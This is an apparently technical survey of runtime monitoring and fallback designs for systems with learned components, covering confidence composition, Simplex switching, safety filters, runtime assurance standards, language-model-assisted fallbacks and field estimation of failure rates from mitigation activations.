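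Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline on the sea floor and avoids obstacles. One learned component detects obstacles by sonar, another estimates the range and heading to the pipeline, and a third controls the vehicle. Verification depends on six assumptions:

- A1: the vehicle is in a state from which verification succeeded.
- A2: it responds to commands as the model predicts.
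- A3: the error in the distance to an obstacle is within a stated limit.
- A4: the errors in the range and heading to the pipeline are within stated limits.
- A5: the detector has not missed an obstacle.
- A6: the detector has not reported a non-existent obstacle.

Requiring all six to hold at once would make the confidence needlessly low, because some are always irrelevant. If the detector reports an obstacle, it has not missed the obstacle, so A5 is irrelevant. If it reports nothing, it has reported neither a false obstacle nor a wrong distance, so A6 and A3 are irrelevant. The confidence should therefore refer to A1, A2, A4 and A5 when the detector reports nothing, and to A1, A2, A3, A4 and A6 when it reports an obstacle.

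The published formula swaps A5 and A6, which contradicts the explanation beside it. A monitor built from the formula would ignore the possibility of a missed obstacle whenever the detector reported no obstacle.

### Calibration

The combined figure means little unless each monitor is calibrated. A monitor is calibrated if, among all the occasions when it gives a probability of 0.9, the assumption holds on 90% of them. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, use two standard measures of miscalibration, the average gap and the largest gap between the stated and the true probability. They add a third that counts only overconfidence:

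conservative calibration error = maximum over p of [p − P(A holds | the monitor's output is p)].

If an assumption holds on only 80% of the occasions when its monitor gives 0.9, the monitor's conservative error is at least 0.1. If the assumption holds on 95% of them, 0.9 is too low, which may cause false alarms but does not hide a danger. A monitor whose conservative error is zero or less never gives a value that is too high.

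Calibration depends on the conditions in which engineers measured it. A monitor calibrated in clear water may be badly overconfident in murky water, where the vehicle needs the monitor most.

### Combining probabilities

If two assumptions are independent and each holds with probability 0.9, both hold with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The true figure can differ when the assumptions fail for related reasons. The effect depends on whether safety requires both assumptions or only one of them, as when either of two sensors is enough:

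| How the failures are related | Both assumptions hold | At least one holds |
|---|---|---|
| Always occur together | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Independent | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Never occur together | 0.80 | 1.00 |

When safety requires two components to both work, multiplying their probabilities of working gives a fairly safe estimate. The true probability is higher than the product if the failures share a cause, and only slightly lower if they rarely coincide. Multiplying is dangerous when one sensor backs up another. If each sensor fails 10% of the time, multiplying gives a 1% chance that both fail, but the chance can be as high as 10% if fog disables both.

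Blurred sonar can make the underwater vehicle miss obstacles, detect false ones and misjudge distances all at once. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore recommend one probabilistic model for all the assumptions about a single component, instead of a separate monitor for each. The 2021 framework still treats different assumptions as conditionally independent. Copulas could represent the dependence, but estimating them would require data in which several assumptions fail.

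The 2021 study compares five ways of combining the monitors, including the product and a weighted average. The average can overstate confidence when safety requires every assumption to hold. If one monitor gives 0.9 and the other 0.3, an equal-weight average is 0.6, although the chance that both assumptions hold cannot exceed 0.3. Ruchkin and colleagues prove limits on calibration error for both the product and the average, but on overconfidence only for the product. In tests on a simulated car climbing a hill and on the underwater vehicle, the combined monitors were better calibrated than the individual ones and predicted safety violations.

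A broken assumption does not always lead to an accident. The pipeline vehicle may respond to commands a little differently from its model and still avoid every obstacle. Confidence in the assumptions is therefore at best a lower bound on the probability of safety, and the bound is useful only if it is reasonably close to that probability. If engineers verify a system only for noise-free sensors, the assumption is false nearly all the time, and the monitor raises alarms continuously. Verifying the system for noisier sensors makes the monitor more useful, but the proof is harder.

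### Estimating the risk directly

Dynamic risk estimation aims to estimate the probability of an accident itself, without starting from a proof. One example is ReSonAte, which, according to Ruchkin and colleagues, represents risks with bow-tie diagrams and uses the probabilities of failure in different system states. A bow-tie diagram has a dangerous event in the middle, its possible causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers on the lines between them represent measures meant to stop one from leading to the next.

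Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a car once in ten hours of driving. The camera-based brakes fail to stop the car in time on 1% of these occasions in clear weather and on 20% in heavy rain. The expected number of collisions is 0.001 an hour in clear weather and 0.02 in rain, so the risk estimate rises twentyfold when it starts to rain, even if no component has made an error yet. Suppose the car also has a radar-based emergency brake that fails 10% of the time. If the two systems fail independently, the risk in rain falls to 0.002 collisions an hour. If rain causes them to fail together, so that the radar brake fails only when the camera-based brakes do, the risk falls only to 0.01.

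ReSonAte therefore has the same problem with dependence between monitors as confidence composition. Ruchkin and colleagues note that it needs either joint data on the monitors or strong independence assumptions. A high accident rate from ReSonAte is a reason to act at once, whereas low confidence in a proof from confidence composition may mean only that the vehicle has entered conditions nobody analysed, where the danger could be large or small.

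Risk estimates also need to allow for limited data. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors based on hidden Markov models, in which the true state evolves as in the taxiing model but the monitor receives only noisy observations of it. In one test case, an aircraft is landing while vehicles cross the runway. The monitor estimates the vehicles' true positions from their perceived positions so far, then calculates the chance of a collision within a fixed number of steps.

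An ordinary model of this kind has a single number for each transition probability. If a situation appears only three times in the training data, that number may be far from the true probability, and the model does not represent this uncertainty. Skurka and colleagues instead use intervals that start wide and shrink as data accumulate. Their monitor reports the highest risk compatible with all the intervals. When the intervals contain the true probabilities, the reported risk is never lower than that of a monitor with the true model.

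In a test where one robot tracked another, the ordinary model underestimated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences, though mostly by small amounts. The interval model almost always overestimated it. The models differed most in a test case built around rare situations, where the ordinary model rated some highly dangerous sequences as low-risk.

In one of the robot tests, the interval model took about 20 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 1.8 for the ordinary model, but 20 milliseconds is still fast enough for many vehicles. Model size is a bigger obstacle. The most detailed airport model, with 21,520 states, did not finish within twelve hours, and every method's estimates on the next largest were far from the ideal. The intervals also cover only uncertainty in the probabilities. When Skurka and colleagues withheld some relevant variables from a simple board-game model,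 even the interval monitor underestimated the risk for some sequences, because no choice of probabilities could make up for the missing variables.

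## Switching from a learned component to a mitigation

An alarm prevents an accident only if the system still has a safe action available. The Simplex architecture builds this requirement into its switching rule. An unverified controller, often a learned one, normally runs the system, and a monitor switches control to a verified fallback while that fallback can still keep the system safe. Lui Sha pioneered the design, which originally let engineers test or update controllers on running systems. It suits learned controllers because engineers need to verify only the fallback and the switching mechanism.

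### The switching condition

Let R be a set of states from which engineers have certified that the fallback can keep the system safe. If x is the present state, u is the learned controller's proposed command and f is a model that predicts the next state, the learned controller may stay in control only while

f(x, u) ∈ R.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the state is its distance d from the obstacle and its speed v. If the fallback brakes at 6 m/s², R contains every state with d > v²/12. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the limit is 33.3 metres. A monitor that checked only the present state could switch slightly too late. Suppose it runs ten times a second and the learned controller accelerates at 3 m/s² between checks. Before the next check, the car covers 2 metres and reaches 20.3 m/s, and it then takes 34.3 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch by the time the car is 36.4 metres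 from the obstacle.

This condition depends on how close the system is to the edge of R, not on whether the learned controller's command is right. The switch happens at the edge even if the command is good, and a bad command well inside R still leaves time to recover.

For more complicated systems, engineers often start from the fallback's region of attraction, the set of states from which it returns the system to a chosen equilibrium. They usually look for a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like quantity that falls at every step while the fallback is in control. The states with V below some limit can serve as R, because V cannot rise to the limit. Every state in the set must also be safe, or the system could pass through a dangerous state on its way back.

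A guarantee of eventual return may not be enough. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, object that existing design methods for backup controllers ignore recovery deadlines and do not try to maximise the safe region. Their method requires V to fall by at least a fixed fraction α at each step:

V(next state) ≤ (1 − α) V(present state).

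With α = 0.05, for example, V falls to a tenth of its initial value within 45 steps. An engineer can therefore calculate the α that the fallback needs to meet a given deadline.

### An inverted pendulum

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a small physical example. A motor turns a horizontal arm, and a rod pivots freely at the arm's end. A neural network with 769 parameters moves the arm to balance the rod upright, and a conventional linear controller serves as the fallback.

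The state x consists of two angles and two angular velocities, and the certified region is the ellipsoid

xᵀPx < 1,

where an optimisation program chose the matrix P to make the ellipsoid as large as possible inside the fallback's region of attraction. The quantity xᵀPx is 0 at the balance point and 1 at the edge of the certified region. In the published example, a strong push left the network unable to keep the rod balanced. The monitor switched, and the fallback restored the balance.

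The monitor checks the current state instead of predicting the next one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a stability guarantee requires the prediction, but they omitted it because computing time was short and the ellipsoid is well inside the true region. The omission caused no problems in their experiments. They also sampled states on the edge of the ellipsoid in simulation, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and found none from which the fallback failed, although sampling cannot prove that no such state exists.

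The monitor also checks whether the network's outputs arrive on time. The network runs under Linux, whose timing is hard to predict, while the monitor and fallback run under a separate real-time operating system on the same chip. The control period is 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.976 milliseconds, which left almost no time for a larger network.

### Checkers, voting and safety filters

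SCSC-153B (2022), guidance from a British professional network called the Safety Critical Systems Club, describes three ways to tolerate wrong outputs from a learned component. It assumes that even the best component will make errors far more often than conventional safety-critical software.

A validity checker is conventional software that rejects implausible outputs and runs the component again, with an adjusted input if the component would otherwise repeat its answer. The design is simple, but loosening the checks to constrain the component less lets more errors through. If a detector misses a pedestrian, its empty list of objects looks just like a correct list for an empty road.

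Parallel voting channels, inspired by redundant avionics, combine the outputs of several components. If each of three detectors independently misses 5% of pedestrians, a majority vote misses 0.7%, but voting doesn't help if all three miss the same pedestrians. The Safety Critical Systems Club warns that it may be hard to make the channels diverse enough, especially if they share much of their training data.

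The remaining design, used in Simplex, puts a conventional channel beside the learned one and adds a safety switch that chooses between them. The conventional channel can perform very poorly as long as it is always safe. The design is attractive because much of the assurance can rest on the conventional channel and the switch.

A safety filter, by contrast, alters the learned controller's command as little as possible instead of replacing the controller. Many filters use a control barrier function h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary, and require

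dh/dt ≥ −αh,

so that the margin can shrink only slowly when it is small. For the car, h can be the spare distance, d − v²/12. If the car's acceleration is u, the requirement becomes

u ≤ 6(αh/v − 1).

With α = 0.5 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the limits are:

| Distance to obstacle | Spare distance | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 83.3 m | 50 m | 1.5 m/s² |
| 63.3 m | 30 m | −1.5 m/s² |
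| 33.3 m | 0 m | −6 m/s² |

If the learned controller commands an acceleration of 1 m/s², the filter leaves it unchanged at 83 metres and replaces it with gentle braking at 63 metres. A Simplex monitor would allow the acceleration until the car had barely enough room to stop, then brake fully.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, review the drawbacks of filters. The software must solve an optimisation problem in every control period, and conflicting constraints may leave it without a solution. Near the boundary, small fluctuations can turn a constraint on and off repeatedly, which makes the control jerky and wears out actuators. Another option is to blend the two controllers' commands gradually, but a mixture is hard to prove safe. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, an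 equal mixture goes straight towards it.

### The time budget

Braking distance is only part of what the fallback needs. The car keeps moving while a sensor takes its measurement, the monitor computes, the system waits for confirmation and the brakes respond. If these delays add up to t seconds and the car brakes at a m/s², it needs a total distance of

vt + v²/(2a).

A car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² takes 33 metres to stop, and a monitor that waits half a second for confirmation adds 10 metres. If an obstacle comes into view 40 metres ahead, braking at once stops the car almost 7 metres short of it, but with the half-second wait the car hits it at 6.3 m/s (23 km/h). In Tempe, Uber's car travelled nearly 20 metres during its one-second action suppression.

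Waiting before switching to a mitigation reduces false alarms, but it helps less when false flags persist from frame to frame. Suppose a monitor checks twenty frames a second and wrongly flags 1% of them, or 720 an hour. If the false flags are independent, requiring three in a row reduces false alarms to about one every 14 hours and delays the response by a tenth of a second, or 2 metres of travel at 20 m/s. Now suppose each false flag is followed by another with probability 0.9. The flags then come in about 72 runs an hour, of which 28 last ten frames or more. Waiting ten frames, or half a second, removes only about 60% of these false alarms, and the system travels 10 metres before responding to a real danger.

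A milder mitigation can start on weaker evidence. If the car in the example brakes at 2 m/s² during the half second of confirmation, it slows to 19 m/s and needs 39.8 metres in total to stop instead of 43.3, so it would stop just short of the obstacle at 40 metres. If the alarm is false, the passengers have felt only a brief slowdown.

Driving more slowly also helps, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At 15 m/s, stopping after a half-second wait takes about 26 metres.

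### Runtime assurance in aircraft

ASTM F3269, an industry standard for aircraft, describes a Simplex-like arrangement, which it calls runtime assurance. The 2017 edition was for unmanned aircraft, but the November 2021 edition, F3269-21, covers aircraft systems in general. ASTM reviews its standards at least every five years, so this edition is due for review by the end of 2026.

The standard calls the unverified component a complex function. A safety monitor watches the system, and a switch hands control to a recovery function if the complex function threatens to take the aircraft outside its safety limits. Engineers must assure the monitor, the switch and the recovery function to the level that the aircraft's function requires, and recovery must begin early enough to prevent a violation. The complex function can then have a lower level of assurance.

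*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, presents a design for a taxiing aircraft based on the 2021 edition. If the network that reads the camera images becomes unreliable, the aircraft can fall back on options ranging from dead reckoning, which estimates position from past speed and direction, to stopping and contacting a remote operator. The monitor normally runs either once or ten times per second. At the slower rate, waiting for the next check can take up to a second of the time budget.

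He and colleagues write the monitor's conditions in temporal logic. Some conditions allow brief dropouts in the network's output, because the steering controller corrects for them. Another is meant to raise an alarm when a heading error above 10 degrees lasts more than ten seconds. At 5 m/s, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees off course drifts 8.7 metres sideways in that time, more than the 8 metres allowed in the earlier TaxiNet analysis. A ten-second wait is therefore safe only at low speed or on a wide runway. The published formula is also wrong, because it requires the error to stay above 10 degrees until it falls to 8 or less, so an error of 9 degrees violates it immediately.

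They used simulation to choose limits on the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline. Over a range of starting positions and headings, nearly every run strayed more than 30 feet (9 metres) from the centreline, and about half strayed more than 40 feet (12 metres). A 30-foot limit would therefore trigger the fallback on almost every run, but a much wider limit could let the aircraft leave the runway.

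### Switching back

If a monitor returns control to the learned controller as soon as the system re-enters the certified region, that controller may push the system out again, and the two controllers could then alternate many times a second. The pendulum's monitor avoids this by switching to the fallback when xᵀPx reaches 1 and switching back only when it falls below 0.1. Nesti and colleagues chose the lower threshold by experiment. Reducing it makes repeated switching less likely but keeps the better-performing learned controller out of use for longer.

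Separate thresholds don't prevent repeated switching if the cause of the first switch is still there. Suppose a fallback stops a car 5 metres from an obstacle that the learned detector has missed. The stationary car is safely inside R, so a rule based only on the state would return control, and the car would move forward and stop again. Before returning control, the system needs either evidence that the cause has gone, such as a new detection of the obstacle, or a person's approval.

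Switching between several fallback controllers can also make the system unstable, even if each is stable on its own. Adhikary and Dey design backup controllers that run at different rates to save computing time, and restrict which switches the software may make between them. Jäger and colleagues allow a change of fallback only if the new one has a shorter guaranteed recovery time, which limits the number of changes during one recovery.

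### Safe regions for the road ahead

A certified region that must cover every possible condition can be needlessly small. Jäger and colleagues studied a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of a path along a pavement. The positions from which its fallback can recover depend on how the path bends, so a single region for all bends can contain only the positions that are safe for every bend.

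They divided the range of curvatures into bins and computed a separate region for each, which took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the fallback. As the robot drives, the monitor estimates the curvature of the path ahead and checks that the robot is in all the regions for the bends it may meet before it has recovered. Bends elsewhere on the route no longer affect this check.

The robot also has two fallbacks. One drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more states, while the other drives at 1.5 m/s and usually recovers faster. The learned controller can stay in control as long as either fallback could recover from the predicted state.

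The simulations reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds, with 1,000 trials of each arrangement. When the monitor predicted one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead, the robot stayed within 1 metre of the path in every trial. The monitor switched at an average of 0.439 metres from the path with both fallbacks available, and at 0.406 metres with only the slower one. Adding the second fallback therefore let the robot stray only about 3 centimetres farther, on average, before the main controller was replaced.

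These simulations used the same equations of motion as the certification. On the physical robot, with injected faults, the largest distances from the path were:

| Prediction ahead | Slower fallback | Faster fallback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
| 0.50 s | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

Only the longest prediction met the requirement in every arrangement. The certified model left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Jäger and colleagues compensated by predicting further ahead, but they chose how far by experiment, so the certification alone no longer guarantees safety. At 0.75 seconds, the robot used little more than half of the permitted metre, which suggests that the monitor took control much earlier than necessary.

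The next test used a network trained to imitate a human driver, with a prediction horizon of 0.6 seconds. Over three runs on an urban track, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path, and the fallbacks took over about once per run, for roughly a second at most. These figures exclude the start and end of each run, where jumps in the planned path caused further switches. The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, out of a control period of 50 milliseconds.

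### Fallbacks that need perception

A verified controller can still fail if its inputs come from a learned component. Suppose a detector misses a stopped truck. The monitor then calculates that the car has plenty of room, and the fallback wouldn't brake even if it were in control. The proof that the fallback can stop within 33 metres is correct, but it assumes that the system has the truck's position.

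Nesti and colleagues' second system, a small rover that drives along corridors, avoids this dependence. Its monitor and fallback use only distances measured by a LiDAR (a laser scanner) and processed by conventional software. The system limits the rover's speed to 1.5 m/s near an obstacle, then to 1 m/s closer in, and finally stops it. After a stop, a person has to acknowledge the event before the network can drive again.

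When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the system ordered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle. In another test, a simulated attacker doubled the network's speed commands, and the rover still finished the course because the speed limits took effect in the bends. The attack did not change the steering; changing it would have made the test harder. Nesti and colleagues kept the side safety zones small because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a corridor 2 metres wide. The small zones were acceptable at the network's normal maximum of 1 m/s, but they did not validate them at the rover's top speed of about 3 m/s.

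Perception Simplex applies the same idea to cars. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, explain that its safety layer finds obstacles with a conventional LiDAR algorithm, whose limits engineers can calculate. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres. An obstacle 0.7 metres high is then detectable from 50 metres, and one 0.4 metres high from only 20. With half a second of delay and braking at 6 m/s², the car could safely drive at up to 21.7 m/s if it had to stop for the taller obstacle, but only 12.8 m/s for the shorter one.

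If the learned detector misses an obstacle that the LiDAR algorithm finds, the safety layer stops the car. But the layer has no lane information, so it may also stop the car for an object beside the road.

Synergistic Simplex reduces these unnecessary stops in two ways. The safety layer can use the learned system's lane detection to brake for obstacles in the car's own lane, release the throttle for those in neighbouring lanes and ignore the rest. It can also report a missed obstacle to the planner and request a new plan. The car follows the new plan only if the plan passes the safety layer's checks. Otherwise, the car brakes.

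Using learned outputs in a safety layer can defeat the layer's purpose, so Bansal and colleagues restrict which ones it may use. The safety layer can't use anything that feeds into the learned obstacle detector, because one fault could then cause errors in both. It can use lane detection, because lane detection and obstacle detection don't depend on each other's outputs.

This condition is weaker than it sounds because both functions use the same sensors. In the experiments, both also belonged to one driving network, TransFuser++, so a poor image could impair both. The safety proof covers missed obstacles only when lane detection is correct. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car needs correct lane detection anyway, just as it needs working brakes. But if a lane error makes a stopped truck appear to be in the neighbouring lane, Synergistic Simplex may only release the throttle where Perception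 Simplex would have braked.

Their own formulas show how much this can matter. Suppose both lane and obstacle detection have failed. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane error causes a system failure by itself, f₂ the probability that the missed obstacle does so if nothing stops the car, and f₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the safety layer. The probability of a system failure is f₁ with Perception Simplex and

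f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁)

with Synergistic Simplex. If f₁ is 0.1, f₂ is 0.9 and f₃ is 0.5, the risk rises from 10% to about 50%, compared with 91% without a safety layer. Bansal and colleagues call the increase marginal, but that depends on f₃, which they did not measure.

They tested the designs in the CARLA simulator by recording the learned system's commands on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present. Each design had ten runs per experiment:

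| Design | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle near lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 7 |

Using lane information removed most of the unnecessary stops, and no car hit the obstacle near the lane. However, the successful runs took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the learned system alone. Replanning was tested separately, in the nuPlan simulator, because TransFuser++ cannot accept outside constraints. With an undetected obstacle in its lane, the car completed 29 of 39 runs by changing lanes before it reached the braking zone.

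The guarantee assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles. It also holds for vehicles moving away from the car, so it is relevant to motorways with separated carriageways. It does not cover a pedestrian stepping into the road.

### Language models that choose a fallback

Stopping is not always the best mitigation, and choosing a better one may require understanding the scene. A delivery drone should go to another site if the roof it is meant to land on is on fire, but geometry alone may not reveal the fire. A large language model might recognise the fire but may take seconds to answer, and a drone flying at 20 m/s travels 40 metres in two seconds.

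AESOP, from *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024), deals with this delay by splitting the work between a fast monitor and a slower language model. The monitor converts a description of the scene into an embedding and compares it with embeddings from normal operation. If the scene is unusual, the language model decides whether the anomaly matters and which fallback to use. Meanwhile, the controller follows a path that keeps every fallback feasible until the answer is due. The fast monitor detected anomalies better than large GPT models that reasoned in text, even when its embeddings came from a relatively small language model.

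Keeping every fallback available is more restrictive than the switching rule for the delivery robot. That robot needs only one fallback that can recover, so its permitted states are the union of the fallbacks' regions. While AESOP waits for the language model to choose a fallback, any of them might be chosen, so the system must stay in the intersection of their regions. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s could either stop in its lane or pull into a lay-by 30 metres ahead. To avoid passing the lay-by during a two-second wait, it would have to brake at 5 m/s² or more from the start, so a false alarm would be almost as disruptive as an emergency stop.

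In later work, the slow reasoning happens before the alarm. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha et al., 2025) describes FORTRESS, which uses large models during normal operation to identify possible fallback goals and anticipate failures. When a monitor raises an alarm, faster software plans a route to one of those goals and avoids areas classified as unsafe. This saves time in an emergency, but the goals may be out of date if the scene has changed since the large models last processed it.

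*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that large general-purpose models should assist with perception and planning but not control a vehicle directly. Other software would check their outputs wherever engineers can specify what counts as correct, and a Simplex layer would remain in place during operation. If a language model chose a roof for a drone to land on, for example, software could check whether the drone had enough battery and a clear route to reach it, but it would be much harder to specify what makes a roof a sensible place to land.

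## Monitoring the mitigations

Each time a system brakes, discards an output or switches to its fallback, it logs an event. Because nobody labels a component's outputs in service, counts of these events are often the best evidence of the component's failure rate. The counts are hard to interpret, because a mitigation that works also prevents the accident that would have shown it was necessary. The mitigation can also fail, sometimes for the same reason as the component.

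### Estimating failures from activations

Let p be the share of demands on which the component fails, where a demand is one occasion on which the system relies on it, such as one stop sign. If the monitor catches a share s of the failures and raises false alarms on a share f of the correct outputs, the activation rate is

a = sp + f(1 − p), which gives p = (a − f)/(s − f).

Suppose the mitigation activates on 3% of demands, s is 0.9 and f is 0.01. The component then fails on about 2.2% of demands (0.02/0.89), and about a third of the activations are false alarms. Rogan and Gladen published the same formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

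With 300 activations in 10,000 demands, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 1.9% to 2.6%. With 30 in 1,000, it runs from 1.1% to 3.4%. Both intervals assume the correct values for s, the share of failures the monitor catches, and f, its false-alarm rate, but engineers usually measure these before deployment. If fog lowers s to 0.5, the same 3% activation rate implies a failure rate of 4.1%. A monitor that catches fewer failures also activates less often, so its decline can look like an improvement in the component.

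The formula is unstable when a is close to f. An activation rate of 1.2% implies a failure rate of 0.2% if f is 1%, but 0.8% if f is 0.5%. The result also depends on what engineers count. A monitor that flags a wet windscreen for ten seconds at twenty frames a second produces 200 alarms from one cause.

Engineers can check s by auditing a random sample of the outputs the monitor accepted. In the example, an audit of 2,000 accepted outputs should find about 5 errors if s is still 0.9 and about 42 if it has fallen to 0.5. Engineers cannot detect this drop by reviewing only the activations, because the errors the monitor misses are all among the accepted outputs.

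### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, connects such measurements to the safety case. Philip Koopman, its principal author, describes a safety performance indicator (SPI) as a metric with a threshold that tests a particular claim in the safety case. If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds as stated, even if nobody has been hurt. The number of kilometres driven without a crash is an SPI only if some claim depends on it.

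For the car that must stop at stop signs, a team might choose these indicators (the thresholds are only illustrations):

| Claim | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The detector rarely misses a sign | Failure rate estimated from activations | 1 in 1,000 signs |
| The monitor catches most misses | Share of audited misses that raised an alarm | 90% |
| The fallback brakes early enough | Fallback stops that end beyond the line | 1 in 100 stops |
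| Unnecessary stops are rare | Emergency stops with no sign or obstacle | 1 per 10,000 km |

Only one of the four is about the learned component. The other three test the monitor and the mitigation. Without them, a team could neglect both until the car had an accident.

A threshold has to allow for chance. If the true rate of unnecessary stops is exactly 1 per 10,000 km, a car still has about an 8% chance of making three or more in that distance. But 300 stops by a fleet over 1,000,000 km would leave little doubt that the true rate is higher. Deaths are too rare to test a claim about them this way in a reasonable time, so teams also need to track earlier, more frequent events, such as late braking.

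Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) call a reason why a claim might not be supported a "defeater". A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt it. An audit in which the monitor caught 70% of misses would rebut the 90% claim in the table. A month of lost logs would only undercut it, but the team would still have to respond, because the monitor might not have been working.

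### Outcomes that treatment changes

Suppose a hospital's alert flags 100 patients, of whom 60 would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 30 of the 60 deteriorations. The hospital's records then show 30 deteriorations among 100 alerts, so the alert's precision appears to be 30% when it is actually 60%. If treatment had prevented 50 deteriorations, the apparent precision would be 10%. A hospital that judged the alert by this figure might switch it off when it was helping the most patients.

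Lenert, Matheny and Walsh described the problem in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019). Retraining on the altered records can make it worse, because the new model learns that patients who resemble the treated ones are at low risk. Caruana and colleagues gave a well-known example in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In their data, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, so a model trained on the data learned that asthma lowers the risk of death.

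In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated this effect with intensive-care records from New York and Boston. A model lost between 9% and 39% of specificity, the share of unaffected patients it correctly leaves unflagged, after doctors had acted on its predictions and the developers had retrained it once. The size of the loss depends on how often doctors follow the alerts and how well the treatment works, both of which the researchers had to assume.

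The most direct remedy is to withhold a random share of the alerts and count how many of those patients deteriorate. About 60% would, which is the figure the hospital needs. To estimate it to within 10 percentage points, the hospital would have to withhold about 92 alerts, and about 28 of those patients would deteriorate when an alert would have prevented it. Few ethics committees would accept that for an alert known to work. Introducing the alert ward by ward gives a similar comparison during the rollout, but it can't detect a decline two years later.

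Another option is to use the flagged patients whom doctors chose not to treat, but these patients are unlikely to be typical. If doctors treat 80 of the 100 and leave 20 who look well, perhaps only 5 of the 20 deteriorate, which again makes the alert look poor. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding medical interventions* (Jean Feng and colleagues, 2022) examines when such data are usable. Its method compares predictions with outcomes among untreated patients who have similar recorded characteristics. It works if the choice of whom to treat is otherwise unrelated to who would deteriorate, or if the bias in that choice stays constant over time. The first condition fails if, for example, a patient is treated because a nurse noticed that they looked grey but didn't record it. The paper's simulations also showed that too much trust in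 a model can delay finding out that its performance has declined, since doctors who follow every alert leave few untreated patients to learn from.

A hospital can also correct for a known treatment effect. If trials show that the treatment halves the risk, 30 observed deteriorations imply that 60 would have occurred without it. If the treatment prevents only a third of deteriorations in this hospital, the correct figure is 45. Counting treatment as a bad outcome avoids the correction, but then any alert a doctor acts on counts as correct, even if the patient would not have deteriorated.

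Vehicle engineers have an advantage because they can simulate what would have happened without the mitigation. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports 47 collisions and other contacts from just over 6 million miles of driving in Arizona by the driverless-car company Waymo. Of these, 18 actually happened and 29 occurred in simulations of what the car would have done if its human operator had not taken over. The simulated count depends on how the simulated road users react, but omitting it would have credited the software with avoiding contacts that the operators prevented.

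### A component and its monitor in the same fog

Suppose a component fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and its monitor misses 1% of failures. If the two are independent, both fail on 1 in 100,000 demands. Now suppose that a tenth of the component's failures occur in fog, where the monitor misses half of them. The probability of a joint failure is then

0.001 × (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.000059,

or 5.9 in 100,000. Fog accounts for a tenth of the component's failures and 85% of the joint ones. A perfect monitor in clear weather would lower the joint rate only to 5.0 in 100,000, while halving the misses in fog would lower it to 3.4.

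In general, let c(x) be the probability that the component fails in conditions x, and m(x) the probability that the monitor would miss a failure in those conditions. Averaged over all conditions, the probability of a joint failure is

E[c(x)m(x)] = E[c(x)] × E[m(x)] + Cov(c, m).

If 1% of demands occur in fog, the product of the averages is about 1.5 in 100,000, and the covariance adds the remaining 4.4 in 100,000. The covariance is negative if the monitor does best where the component does worst, which is what engineers hope for when they choose a monitor. To estimate the covariance, they have to test the component and the monitor under the same conditions, because separate test reports contain only the averages.

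### The possibly perfect channel

In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a way to multiply probabilities safely even when the same conditions affect both channels. Their second channel is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it contains no faults and never fails on any demand. Engineers may be unsure whether the channel is perfect, but the answer is fixed by its design and doesn't change with operating conditions such as fog.

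Let P be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand and q the probability that the simple one is imperfect. The system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect, and these two are independent once P and q are known, so

P(system fails) ≤ P × q.

The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that an imperfect channel fails every time the complex one does. With P at 1 in 1,000 and q at 1%, the result is 1 in 100,000, the same as in the naive calculation, but without any assumption about fog.

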